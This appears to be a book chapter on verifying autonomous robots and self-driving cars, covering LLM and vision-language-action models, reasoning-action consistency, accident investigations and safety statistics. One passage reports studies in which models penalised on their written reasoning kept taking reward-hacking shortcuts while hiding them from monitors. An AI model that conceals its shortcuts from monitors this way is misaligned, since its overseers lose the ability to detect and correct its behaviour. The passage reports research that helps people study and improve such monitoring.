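A real robot has camera images instead of a list of facts. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that prompts a model with the user's instruction, the current images, the measured positions of the joints and gripper, and a short history of earlier actions. The model returns an immediate objective, several candidate movements and a predicted result. A checking program rejects movements that the arm can't make. If it rejects them all, it sends the reasons back to the model, which tries again. After each short movement, the model receives new images.

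Four recent models scored between 86% and 99% in simulation on tasks that mainly tested whether they understood an instruction, such as picking up the block of the right colour. On harder manipulation, such as pouring and scooping, they scored between 39% and 47%. All four scored zero on stacking bowls, mostly because they kept failing to grip the rim. The checker couldn't prevent this, because a position the arm can reach may still be the wrong place to hold a bowl.

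*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests of Astra, a language model, on eight real robots, from single arms to a humanoid. The model had no demonstrations or training for these robots. It used the cameras and notes written by people, which included joint limits and, on some robots, where to grip an object. Most trials were limited to 60 minutes. An operator held an emergency stop throughout, and a person judged whether the task had succeeded.

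| Task on real robots | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth (one robot) | 2 of 4 |
| Finding and driving to things (one robot) | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug (three robots) | 0 of 11 |

Some trials ended because the hardware could not continue. Two plug insertions ended when a joint collision triggered a fault, and a robot's torso overheated on both attempts to collect flowers. In simulation, Astra could often recover by trying again, but a real robot may have dropped the object or damaged a motor before it can try again.

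The researchers also observed failures in simulation that came from wrong beliefs about the result. Astra once concluded that a mug was hanging on a peg because the handle and the peg overlapped in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table. A validator would have passed the plan, since in the validator's model the action "hang up the mug" leaves the mug on the peg. In a simulated home, Astra left a refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to a table. The door was closed by the end, so a check of the final state would have missed this failure too.

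### One network from camera to motion

A vision-language-action model is a network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. A widely used example is π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence released in 2025. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), the π0 family combines a vision-language model with a smaller network called an action expert. The action expert starts from random numbers and adjusts them in several steps until they form a plausible short sequence of movements, called a chunk. π0.5 can also first generate a subtask in text, such as "pick up the plate", and then produce the movements for it.

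End-to-end driving applies the same idea to cars. Tesla's release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, from early 2024, describe one network that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Research models are easier to examine because their developers publish them. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests four driving models, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5. Alpamayo-1.5 takes images from four cameras and the car's recent motion, and writes one sentence, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". A part of the model called the action expert then produces a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds.

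These models barely separate perceiving from planning. Neither has to produce a list of objects with distances, since its information about a pedestrian is spread across many internal numbers. The subtask or sentence resembles a plan, but the action expert also receives information from the images and can produce actions that don't match the text. The only clear boundary comes after the trajectory or chunk, when conventional control software moves the wheels or joints.

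In the dusk example, the controller's command was g(h(x, e)), where h estimated the gap and g turned that estimate into braking. An end-to-end network computes the command without a separate estimate passing from h to g, so a perception contract has nothing to limit. Proving properties of the whole network instead is far beyond current methods. The robot model in *ScaleVLA* (2026) has 552 billion parameters, 4,000 times as many as the 138-million-parameter image classifier in the verification competition.

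### Slow models and fast controllers

Large models reason well but slowly, so engineers often pair one with a smaller, faster network, much as the three-layer robots of the 1990s ran a slow planner above quick feedback loops. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* compares several ways to pair Astra with π0.5 on the same set of simulated tasks:

| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
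| Astra alone | 15.6% |
| Astra sets subgoals and π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8% |
| Astra reviews π0.5's proposed movements, four at a time | 25.8% |
| Astra alone, with notes it made from demonstrations | 29.7% |
| Astra reviews the movements and also has the notes | 54.2% |

The pair worked well only when Astra could accept, change or reject each movement before the robot made it. Reviewing movements one at a time was slightly less successful than reviewing four together (23.6%) and used almost three times as much computation. Even the best set-up failed on nearly half the tasks.

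These figures don't include waiting time, because the simulator paused whenever Astra was computing. With the notes and the standard step limit, which allows at most 76 seconds of movement, the same tasks averaged 55 minutes of computing. With up to ten times as many steps, attempts averaged more than three hours. On a real humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run reasoning, while a separate controller handled walking.

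A plan can be out of date before the robot acts on it. In a simulated kitchen where time kept running, Astra, watching an egg, correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took 8 seconds. The burner went off about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg had charred. If a car's planner took 8 seconds, in that time the car in the dusk example would travel 120 metres and someone walking at 1.5 metres per second could cross a three-lane road. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving.

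Fast networks have a milder version of this problem. If a car commits to one second of motion at a time and a pedestrian steps out just after the camera takes an image, the car travels 15 metres before a new image can affect its path. The car could instead make a new plan every tenth of a second, but successive plans may then disagree, and a car that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right may drive straight into it.

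Engineers can reduce the risk by attaching conditions to a plan. A plan to overtake might depend on the left lane being clear, and the fast controller would check this with every sensor reading and brake if the lane were no longer clear. The planner can also start from a prediction of where everyone will be when the plan is ready. Both methods depend on perception, and prediction also requires a model of how pedestrians move.

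### Explicit interfaces or joint training?

Engineers disagree about whether autonomous systems should keep separate modules for perception and planning. Those in favour want the modules to exchange information in a form that people and programs can read. Much of the available mathematics depends on having this information. For example, the failure probabilities for the taxiing aircraft came from comparing the network's position estimates with the true positions, which is possible only if the network outputs an estimate. After a failure, readable records can also show whether a car failed to detect a pedestrian or detected them and chose a bad path.

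Supporters of joint training answer that a hand-made interface discards useful information. Suppose a detector passes on only objects that it rates at least 50% likely to be real. If it rates a pedestrian in the shadows at 40%, it leaves the pedestrian out of what it sends to the planner, although a 40% chance is ample reason to slow down. Engineers could have the detector pass on the 40% estimate, but the interface would still omit the fact that the pedestrian was looking at a phone unless someone had thought to include it.

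Training the parts separately may also give too much weight to errors that matter little. A detector trained on its own might count every 20% error in distance equally, even though only the errors made near a pedestrian make the car brake too late. Training the whole system on its final motion puts more weight on the errors that change what the car does.

The robot studies offer some support for joint training. When Astra could give π0.5 only subgoals, the pair did no better than π0.5 alone, so the narrow interface evidently lost whatever Astra could have added. Huang and colleagues list specialised robot networks that scored 63% to 66% on the manipulation tasks where the four language models scored 39% to 47%. But those networks had their own training, which may explain the gap better than the interface does.

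Other results favour a hand-made interface. Astra succeeded in 15.6% of tasks when it chose gripper positions and left the joint angles to conventional software, but in 9.7% when it set the joint angles itself. Its reviews of π0.5's movements also relied on software that translated joint angles into gripper positions. None of these experiments trained the same network on the same data with and without an explicit interface, so they can't settle whether training the parts together leads to fewer errors. The case for explicit interfaces is clearer where engineers need proof, because they have no comparable method of proof for a large end-to-end network.

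Hybrid designs try to keep the advantages of both by having one network drive while an independent program checks its trajectory before the car follows it. A trajectory is a list of future positions, so the program can test it with the braking formula and, if the trajectory fails, switch to a trusted backup, as in run-time assurance. *Commit2Drive* (2026) treats the model's written decisions as commitments that its trajectory should match. According to the paper, training can encourage this agreement, but guaranteed limits still come mainly from rule-based programs outside the model.

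The checking program needs to know where the pedestrian is, and an end-to-end network may not provide that. If it doesn't, the checking program needs its own perception system, which is an optional precaution in a car with separate modules.

### Do the stated reasons match the actions?

Models such as Alpamayo-1.5 write a reason before they act, which seems to provide a plan that people can inspect without the need for separate modules. Manalu and colleagues tested whether these reasons can be trusted as plans. In scenes where a model had written that it would go left or right, they compared the stated direction with the side on which its trajectory ended.

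AutoVLA, a model that writes out its reasoning and then generates its path in the same sequence, produced a path that matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than a coin toss. The measure may understate Alpamayo's consistency, because its sentences often describe small shifts within a lane. On a road that bends right, for example, a car can move left around a truck and still end up to the right of where it started. Even so, an inspector who had only the sentence would have learned almost nothing about where the car was going.

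Agreement doesn't prove that the reasoning controls the car either. The researchers also edited the models' reasoning before the models produced a trajectory, and compared the effect with that of a harmless rewording. Giving AutoVLA a decision from a different scene moved its path about 1 centimetre more than a rewording did. Deleting the text moved the path by 45 centimetres. AutoVLA's path evidently depends on having some text there, but much less on what the text says. The input images and driving instruction may determine both the text and the path, which would explain why the two usually agree.

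Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to the content. Rewriting its decision moved the path by 64 centimetres on average, about a fifth of the effect of blanking its cameras. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that the text had no measurable influence on the same model, even when the inserted reasons called for emergency braking or hard acceleration. It concluded that the path depended mainly on the images and the car's recent motion. The experiments used different scenes and edits, so the size of the text's effect is uncertain, but neither found a large one.

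The stated reasons did change with the scene. When Manalu and colleagues erased the object named in a model's stated reason, the new text no longer mentioned it. This suggests that the text can help engineers find out what a model has detected. It still can't replace a symbolic plan. A robot with a symbolic plan carries out the listed steps, so engineers can check what it will try to do by checking the list. With Alpamayo, they would have to check the trajectory as well as the sentence.

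Developers can train driving models so that their stated reasons match their actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) found that models trained purely for accurate trajectories were among the most likely to give reasons that didn't fit their actions. Training for consistency reduced the mismatch but increased trajectory error by about 5%. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) instead proposes a monitor that compares the reasoning with the trajectory while the car drives. Such a monitor could catch a car that writes "left" and then turns right, but AutoVLA would usually pass the check even though its reasoning has little influence on its path.

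Training a model on its written reasoning can also make that reasoning less honest. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on its newest language model, describes an example from a small training run separate from any production model. The run penalized shortcuts, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended, and the penalty also fell on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end, according to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

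Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning during the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had similarly reported that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught models to hide their intent.

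Rewarding a driving model for consistency between its explanation and its driving is safer in one respect, because a grader can compare "nudge left" with the actual trajectory. But the grader can't use the trajectory to check "because of the cyclist", since the car might have taken the same path for another reason. The model could therefore learn to give whichever reason the grader rates as plausible. Engineers can test the stated reason by erasing the cyclist from the images and running the model again, but there isn't time to do this while the car is in traffic.

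## Which function failed in the accidents on record?

After a car crash, investigators can replay the recorded sensor data and compare what the software registered at each moment with what was on the road. Detailed records exist for a test car that killed a pedestrian, a robotaxi that dragged one, and two airliners that crashed within five months of each other. Less information is public about the driverless cars that entered closed motorway lanes in 2026 without hurting anyone. In most of these cases, the fault doesn't lie in perception, reactive control or planning alone.

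### A pedestrian with no history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car was approaching at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

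The sensors found her early. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The timeline from NTSB shows how the software interpreted her from then on:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
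| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking |
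| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans to slow gently |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It assumed that an unknown object was standing still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It could have predicted the crossing from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Its designers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals.

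The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and took 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. With these limits, a car at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, so the software had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver's last chance to stop came at about the same moment. At that point, the software still predicted that a bicycle would stay in the next lane, and the operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television show.

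When the software recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not to make one less severe, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

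The delay may have mattered less than the limits on braking. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that without the delay, the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph, because the brakes would have been building up force. Uber later allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

A perception test that checked only whether the software had detected an object would have found no fault. A check for repeated reclassification could have raised an alarm about four seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop, though it might also raise many unnecessary alarms. The car already had a backup for reactive control, Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Uber switched it off while its own software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting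 commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Uber could have checked the planner's assumptions with existing technology. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators occasionally encountered people crossing between crosswalks, and their training covered such encounters.

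### A robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of an empty robotaxi. The robotaxi's operator, Cruise, hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct what happened next and released a redacted version of the analysis (Cruise, 2024).

The robotaxi had accurately tracked both the Nissan and the woman, who had crossed the robotaxi's lane against the signal and stopped in the Nissan's. Almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, not what would happen if they hit each other.

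The Nissan struck the woman 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. She landed in the robotaxi's lane with 0.78 seconds left, and Exponent calculates that this was the last moment when braking could have avoided contact. By then, the software was classifying her only intermittently. It reacted to an unidentified obstacle and commanded braking with 0.25 seconds left. If it had responded to the Nissan's collision, it would have had about two seconds more than it had when she landed.

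The robotaxi ran her over and stopped 1.78 seconds after impact. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again, with her underneath. Just before impact, the LiDAR sensors used to locate collisions could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software classified the crash as a side collision. The robotaxi was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped because one wheel was no longer turning in step with the others.

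Other evidence contradicted the finding of a side collision. The front wheel had gone over something, and a side camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout. A monitor that compared these signals might have stopped the car from moving, but it would have needed a way to recognise legs under a vehicle. The brakes and steering carried out their commands correctly, so a check on them would have found nothing wrong with the pull-over.

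A check on the decision rules could have worked without better perception, because the collision software already treated everything that wasn't a motor vehicle as a possible person. Engineers could have tested the rule that the car never drives on after hitting a possible person unless a human approves. A model checker could have found, before any crash, that the pull-over protocol breaks this rule.

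Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car should at least have waited for approval from Cruise's remote staff, who connected to it within five seconds of the impact, while it was pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) likewise concludes that waiting for them could have prevented the dragging. But a car that waits may block traffic or get hit from behind, which is why designers want it to pull over.

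### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The software involved, MCAS, is automated but not autonomous. It follows a fixed rule, pushing the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) gets too high in manual flight with the flaps retracted. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but a reading from one could trigger MCAS, according to Business Insider.

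The day before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, mechanics replaced its left sensor with one that was off by 21 degrees. The test after installation did not reveal the error. The next day, the two sensors disagreed by about 21 degrees before the aircraft left the ground. MCAS first acted more than two minutes later, once the flaps were up. It moved the tail's horizontal stabiliser by 2.3 units on the trim scale within about ten seconds. The crew's first correction reversed only 0.9 units of that, and MCAS kept activating.

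The crew therefore had only seconds to respond to each activation, although the fault had been detectable for minutes. The pilots of the previous flight had met the same fault and stopped MCAS by cutting power to the stabiliser trim. They did not mention this in their report after landing, and the aircraft's manual didn't describe MCAS.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the two angle-of-attack sensors agreed until shortly after take-off. The left one then jumped to 74.5 degrees, according to The Seattle Times, although an aircraft typically risks stalling before it reaches 20. A simple test for impossible values would have caught this reading. It might have missed the fault on the Lion Air flight, where the sensor read 21 degrees too high, because an aircraft about to stall could produce a reading that high. Comparing the two sensors would have caught both faults. A better test after installation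 could have helped only Lion Air, because the Ethiopian sensor was still working on the ground.

For reactive control, the check would have to cover a sequence of commands, as with ACAS Xu, because commands that are harmless one at a time can add up. Boeing's redesign of MCAS addresses both problems. Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* quotes the company as saying that MCAS will now act only if both sensors agree, will activate only once in response to a false reading, and will never push harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. If both sensors had the same fault, comparing them would not reveal it, but the limits on MCAS's response would still help.

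When two sensors disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, so the new MCAS stays off. This works because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, whereas a driverless car can't keep driving without its perception.

### Closed lanes on the motorway

Waymo's robotaxis entered motorway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026, without any collisions or injuries, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that six cars in Phoenix did not recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them, and that seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

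The recall report includes no second-by-second timeline, so we can't tell how long each car had to react. In Phoenix, the road authorities had planned the closures in advance, so Waymo could have learned of them before the cars set off. Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days, probably because cars with the same software make the same mistake when they reach the same kind of obstacle. One human driver's mistake at a closed ramp doesn't make the next driver more likely to repeat it in this way.

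Waymo attributes the choice of path in the Bay Area events to "inappropriately prioritizing" other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Failing to recognise the zone is a perception problem, while recognising it but prioritising another hazard is a planning problem. The remedy covers both by improving recognition, changing the priorities and making the car slow down when it may be in a construction zone.

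The two faults would need different checks. Tests with recorded or staged closures could measure how often the software recognises them. If the software's priorities are written as explicit rules, a model checker could find cases where avoiding another hazard sends the car into a closed lane. A collision filter would have helped little, because a closed lane can be free of obstacles right up to where people are working.

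Waymo finished updating the software on its driverless cars by 29 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo said that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

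### How an error gets from one function to the next

Perception and the stage after it both contributed to the Tempe crash. The software had a position for the woman throughout, but the perception error became dangerous because the next stage treated an unknown object with no history as stationary. That is reasonable for a cardboard box but not for something that might be a person. A more cautious planner would have allowed for movement in any direction at walking speed. At 1.5 metres per second, a person covers 3.9 metres in 2.6 seconds, almost the width of a lane on that road. Such a planner could have started slowing down while stopping was still possible, but it would also slow down for many harmless objects beside the road.

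In San Francisco, the car wrongly registered a collision on its side and pulled over, because its designers had assumed that a car hit there could do so safely. MCAS issued repeated commands in response to a wrong angle reading because its designers let it rely on one sensor. In both cases, engineers who tested the later stage alone, with correct inputs, could have found that it worked as specified.

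A weakness in sensing can also lead designers to weaken a car's reactions. Uber knew that its perception software raised false alarms, so it delayed the brakes and relied on the operator to make up for the software's limits. But Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car in autumn 2017, which left the operator without a backup, and according to the NTSB it rarely checked whether operators were paying attention.

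Several of these accidents could have been prevented at more than one point. The robotaxi would have made an emergency stop if it had recognised the collision as frontal. With a correct map, it would have identified its lane as the outermost one and probably stayed where it was. Either correction might have been enough, so treating one error as the failure is partly a choice.

Some failures seem to belong mainly to one function. In another Waymo recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down, but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off while its lights were still flashing. In both cases, the cars evidently detected enough to begin the right response but then made the wrong choice.

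### What a few accidents can establish

Accidents are a selected sample, because investigators study the cases in which someone got hurt, and the same error on an empty road may leave no record. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the test car, so the fatal crash was not typical. Four cases can't show how often perception fails compared with planning. They also can't show whether a fleet is safer than human drivers, because that comparison requires figures for all the miles the fleet has driven.

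Investigators also assign causes after they know the outcome, and they can disagree about the same data. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have either. Cruise went further in its own summary, writing that the car "unavoidably struck her". Koopman read the same timeline and objected that the car could have stopped if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. He also pointed out that it had accelerated towards her earlier, while she was still in the crosswalk in front of it. The two sides disagree partly about the standard, since a system whose makers promote its fast reactions arguably ought to do better than a reasonable human.

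Who pays for an investigation can also affect what it covers. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm behind the Cruise report had both Cruise and its owner, GM, as clients, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Exponent's analysis relied on data from Cruise and left out Cruise's overall safety systems and culture. Simulations of how a crash might have gone differently have a similar weakness. Uber reported that its updated software would have braked more than four seconds before the Tempe impact, but its engineers knew about that crash when they updated the software.

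The recorded order of events is less open to dispute than the causes. Whichever function an investigator blames, the data include the classification changes in Tempe and the movement after the stop in San Francisco. A single recorded event can disprove a general claim. One crash shows that a planner can't assume people cross only at crosswalks, even if they rarely cross elsewhere. Likewise, the November incursions show that Waymo's June update did not keep its cars out of construction zones, though they don't show whether it made such mistakes rarer.

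## Can evidence about the parts add up to trust in the whole?

The accidents show that a vehicle can fail even when some of its parts work as specified. To guard against this, engineers can write down what each part needs from the others and what it delivers in return. This is assume-guarantee reasoning: each part guarantees something on the assumption that the other parts keep their own guarantees. For the car at dusk, the promises might be:

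- **Perception:** on lit streets in dry weather, at up to 15 metres per second, the estimated gap is within 2 metres of the true one.
- **Planning:** if the estimates are that accurate, the planner never asks for a speed from which the car couldn't stop in time.
- **Reactive control:** if the estimates are that accurate and the plan leaves room to stop, the car stays at least 3 metres from the pedestrian and never exceeds 15 metres per second.

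Engineers can check each part's guarantee separately, using whatever method suits that part. They then have to check that every assumption behind these guarantees is either guaranteed by another part or a condition of the operational design domain.

These promises are circular, because perception relies on the controller to limit the speed and the controller relies on perception. Circular promises can be worthless. If two people each promise to pay provided that the other pays, both can pay nothing without breaking a promise. Engineers avoid this by wording each promise so that it holds at one time step if the others held at every earlier step. If all the promises hold when the car sets off, they then hold at every later step.

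Guarantees about sensors and learned software will sometimes fail. Suppose the guarantees for sensing, fast reaction and planning each fail in at most 0.1% of hours. In 10,000 hours, each fails in at most 10, so at most 30 hours, or 0.3%, contain any failure. This bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, because overlap only lowers the total, to at most 10 hours if the failures always coincide. Independence does matter for redundant sensors, because the benefit of a second sensor depends on how rarely it fails together with the first.

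The bound isn't guaranteed to hold if one of its assumptions is false. Engineers can allow for this if they know how often the assumption will be false, but not if nobody wrote it down. For example, if they measured the 0.1% for perception on dry streets, it doesn't apply in rain. If the car drives in rain in at most 0.05% of hours, the total rises to 0.35%.

### One requirement at three levels

Guarantees about the parts also differ in kind. Leahy and colleagues show this with the ten-foot rule from the dusk example, which involves signals, decisions and execution. They argue that engineers may be able to verify any one of these levels, but that moving between them is much harder because the statements at each level have different meanings.

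The evidence from earlier sections has this problem. A detector test gives a percentage, such as "finds 95% of the pedestrians in these images". A model checker proves a statement about beliefs, such as "whenever the agent believes a pedestrian is ahead, it chooses to stop". A proof about the controller concerns distances, such as "if braking starts at a gap of 21.75 metres, the car stops 3 metres short".

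To combine a detector's test results with a proof about the controller, engineers have to decide how detections become a belief. Suppose the agent forms the belief that a pedestrian is present after three detections in a row, and the controller's proof requires that belief within five frames. If each frame has a 95% chance of detection and misses are independent, the belief forms in time in 94.3% of cases, but the proof requires it every time. The detection rate and the proof can therefore both be correct without together showing that the car stops.

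A similar difficulty arises when engineers start with a requirement for the whole system and divide it among the parts. Leahy and colleagues consider a requirement of less than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Testing it directly would mean running an unverified system on the road for a long time. Engineers of conventional systems instead use the overall requirement to set reliability targets for the sensors, actuators and control system. With three parts, each might be allowed to cause a third of an accident per million hours. This works only if every possible accident involves a part that misses its target, and Leahy and colleagues say research is still needed on how to verify that such a breakdown is correct and complete. An accident can also come from a badly chosen rule, since the robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco was following its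 rule for side collisions.

### A pipe on the seabed and a grip in orbit

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables, based on a low-cost craft called BlueROV. It has no GPS, communicates poorly, drifts in currents and perceives its surroundings by sonar. Its engineers used two kinds of diagram to break down its main objective, which is to follow the pipe without hitting anything. A bowtie diagram puts a hazard in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, with safeguards in between. Goal Structuring Notation draws an argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

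The team verified the neural networks that interpret the sonar images, as well as some aspects of the closed loop. It also calculated reachable sets during operation to allow for uncertainty about the environment. This can replace an assumption made before deployment, such as a maximum current, with a more recent estimate. The workshop report still lists environmental uncertainty and partial observability as open problems for this vehicle, and every guarantee about its parts depends on them.

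The debris-catching arm needs a longer chain of guarantees. Its 20 requirements cover the point cloud (a three-dimensional map of the target's surface), the choice of grasp point, collisions, the place of contact and the force of the grip. The choice of grasp point depends on the quality of the point cloud, and the contact depends on the quality of the arm's movement. The engineers analysed an existing system, and their run-time monitors detected faults they had deliberately introduced.

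Even so, tests on the real arm exposed gaps that simulation had missed. A simulator can hide a false assumption because the assumption may be built into the simulated part. For example, a simulated arm may go exactly where the software sends it, while a real one bends or slips. A proof about the grasping software that assumes exact movement would be equally valid in both cases, but its assumption would be true only of the simulated arm.

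### How many miles are enough?

Testing the whole vehicle avoids these gaps because a test drive involves every function and every unwritten assumption. However, this testing takes many miles.

Suppose a car has a fatal crash with probability p in each mile, independently of the other miles. The chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If a system drives n miles without a fatal crash, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any fatal crash rate p per mile that would make this record less than 5% likely. The limit is where e^(−pn) = 0.05, which gives pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

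In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to American roads, where 32,719 people died in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles without a death, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from their study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

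A single death during testing raises the distance needed to show that self-driving cars are probably no worse than human drivers to about 435 million miles. Showing that they are 20% better takes about 5 billion miles, according to RAND's estimate as quoted in *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). A rough calculation shows why. If the cars' true death rate is 20% lower, human drivers would cause 25% more deaths over the same distance. Chance variation in a count of D deaths is about √D, so 0.25 × D has to exceed 1.645 × √D for 95% confidence. That requires about 43 deaths, or 5 billion miles at the lower rate. *Automated Driving System Safety* objects that such calculations rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten crashes.

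Aviation engineers had met this problem long before. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Airliner designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule above, showing this for a program would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running at once. Butler and Finelli also examined building several versions of a program, and questioned the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complained that Kalra and Paddock's paper does not mention this work.

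### 271 million driverless miles

Cars are easier to test than airliners because people accept a much higher accident rate on the road, and because injuries are far more common than deaths. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its own analysis compares the crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

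| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance, a difference too large to be due to chance. The main doubts are about the comparison itself. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that crashes per mile don't show whether the benchmark, places and driving conditions match.

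Waymo adjusts its human benchmark to make it more comparable with its own driving, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. It also increases the human injury crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82%.

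The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and many old cars. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data count against this explanation. In a study of 25 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, the robotaxis had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars of all ages. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

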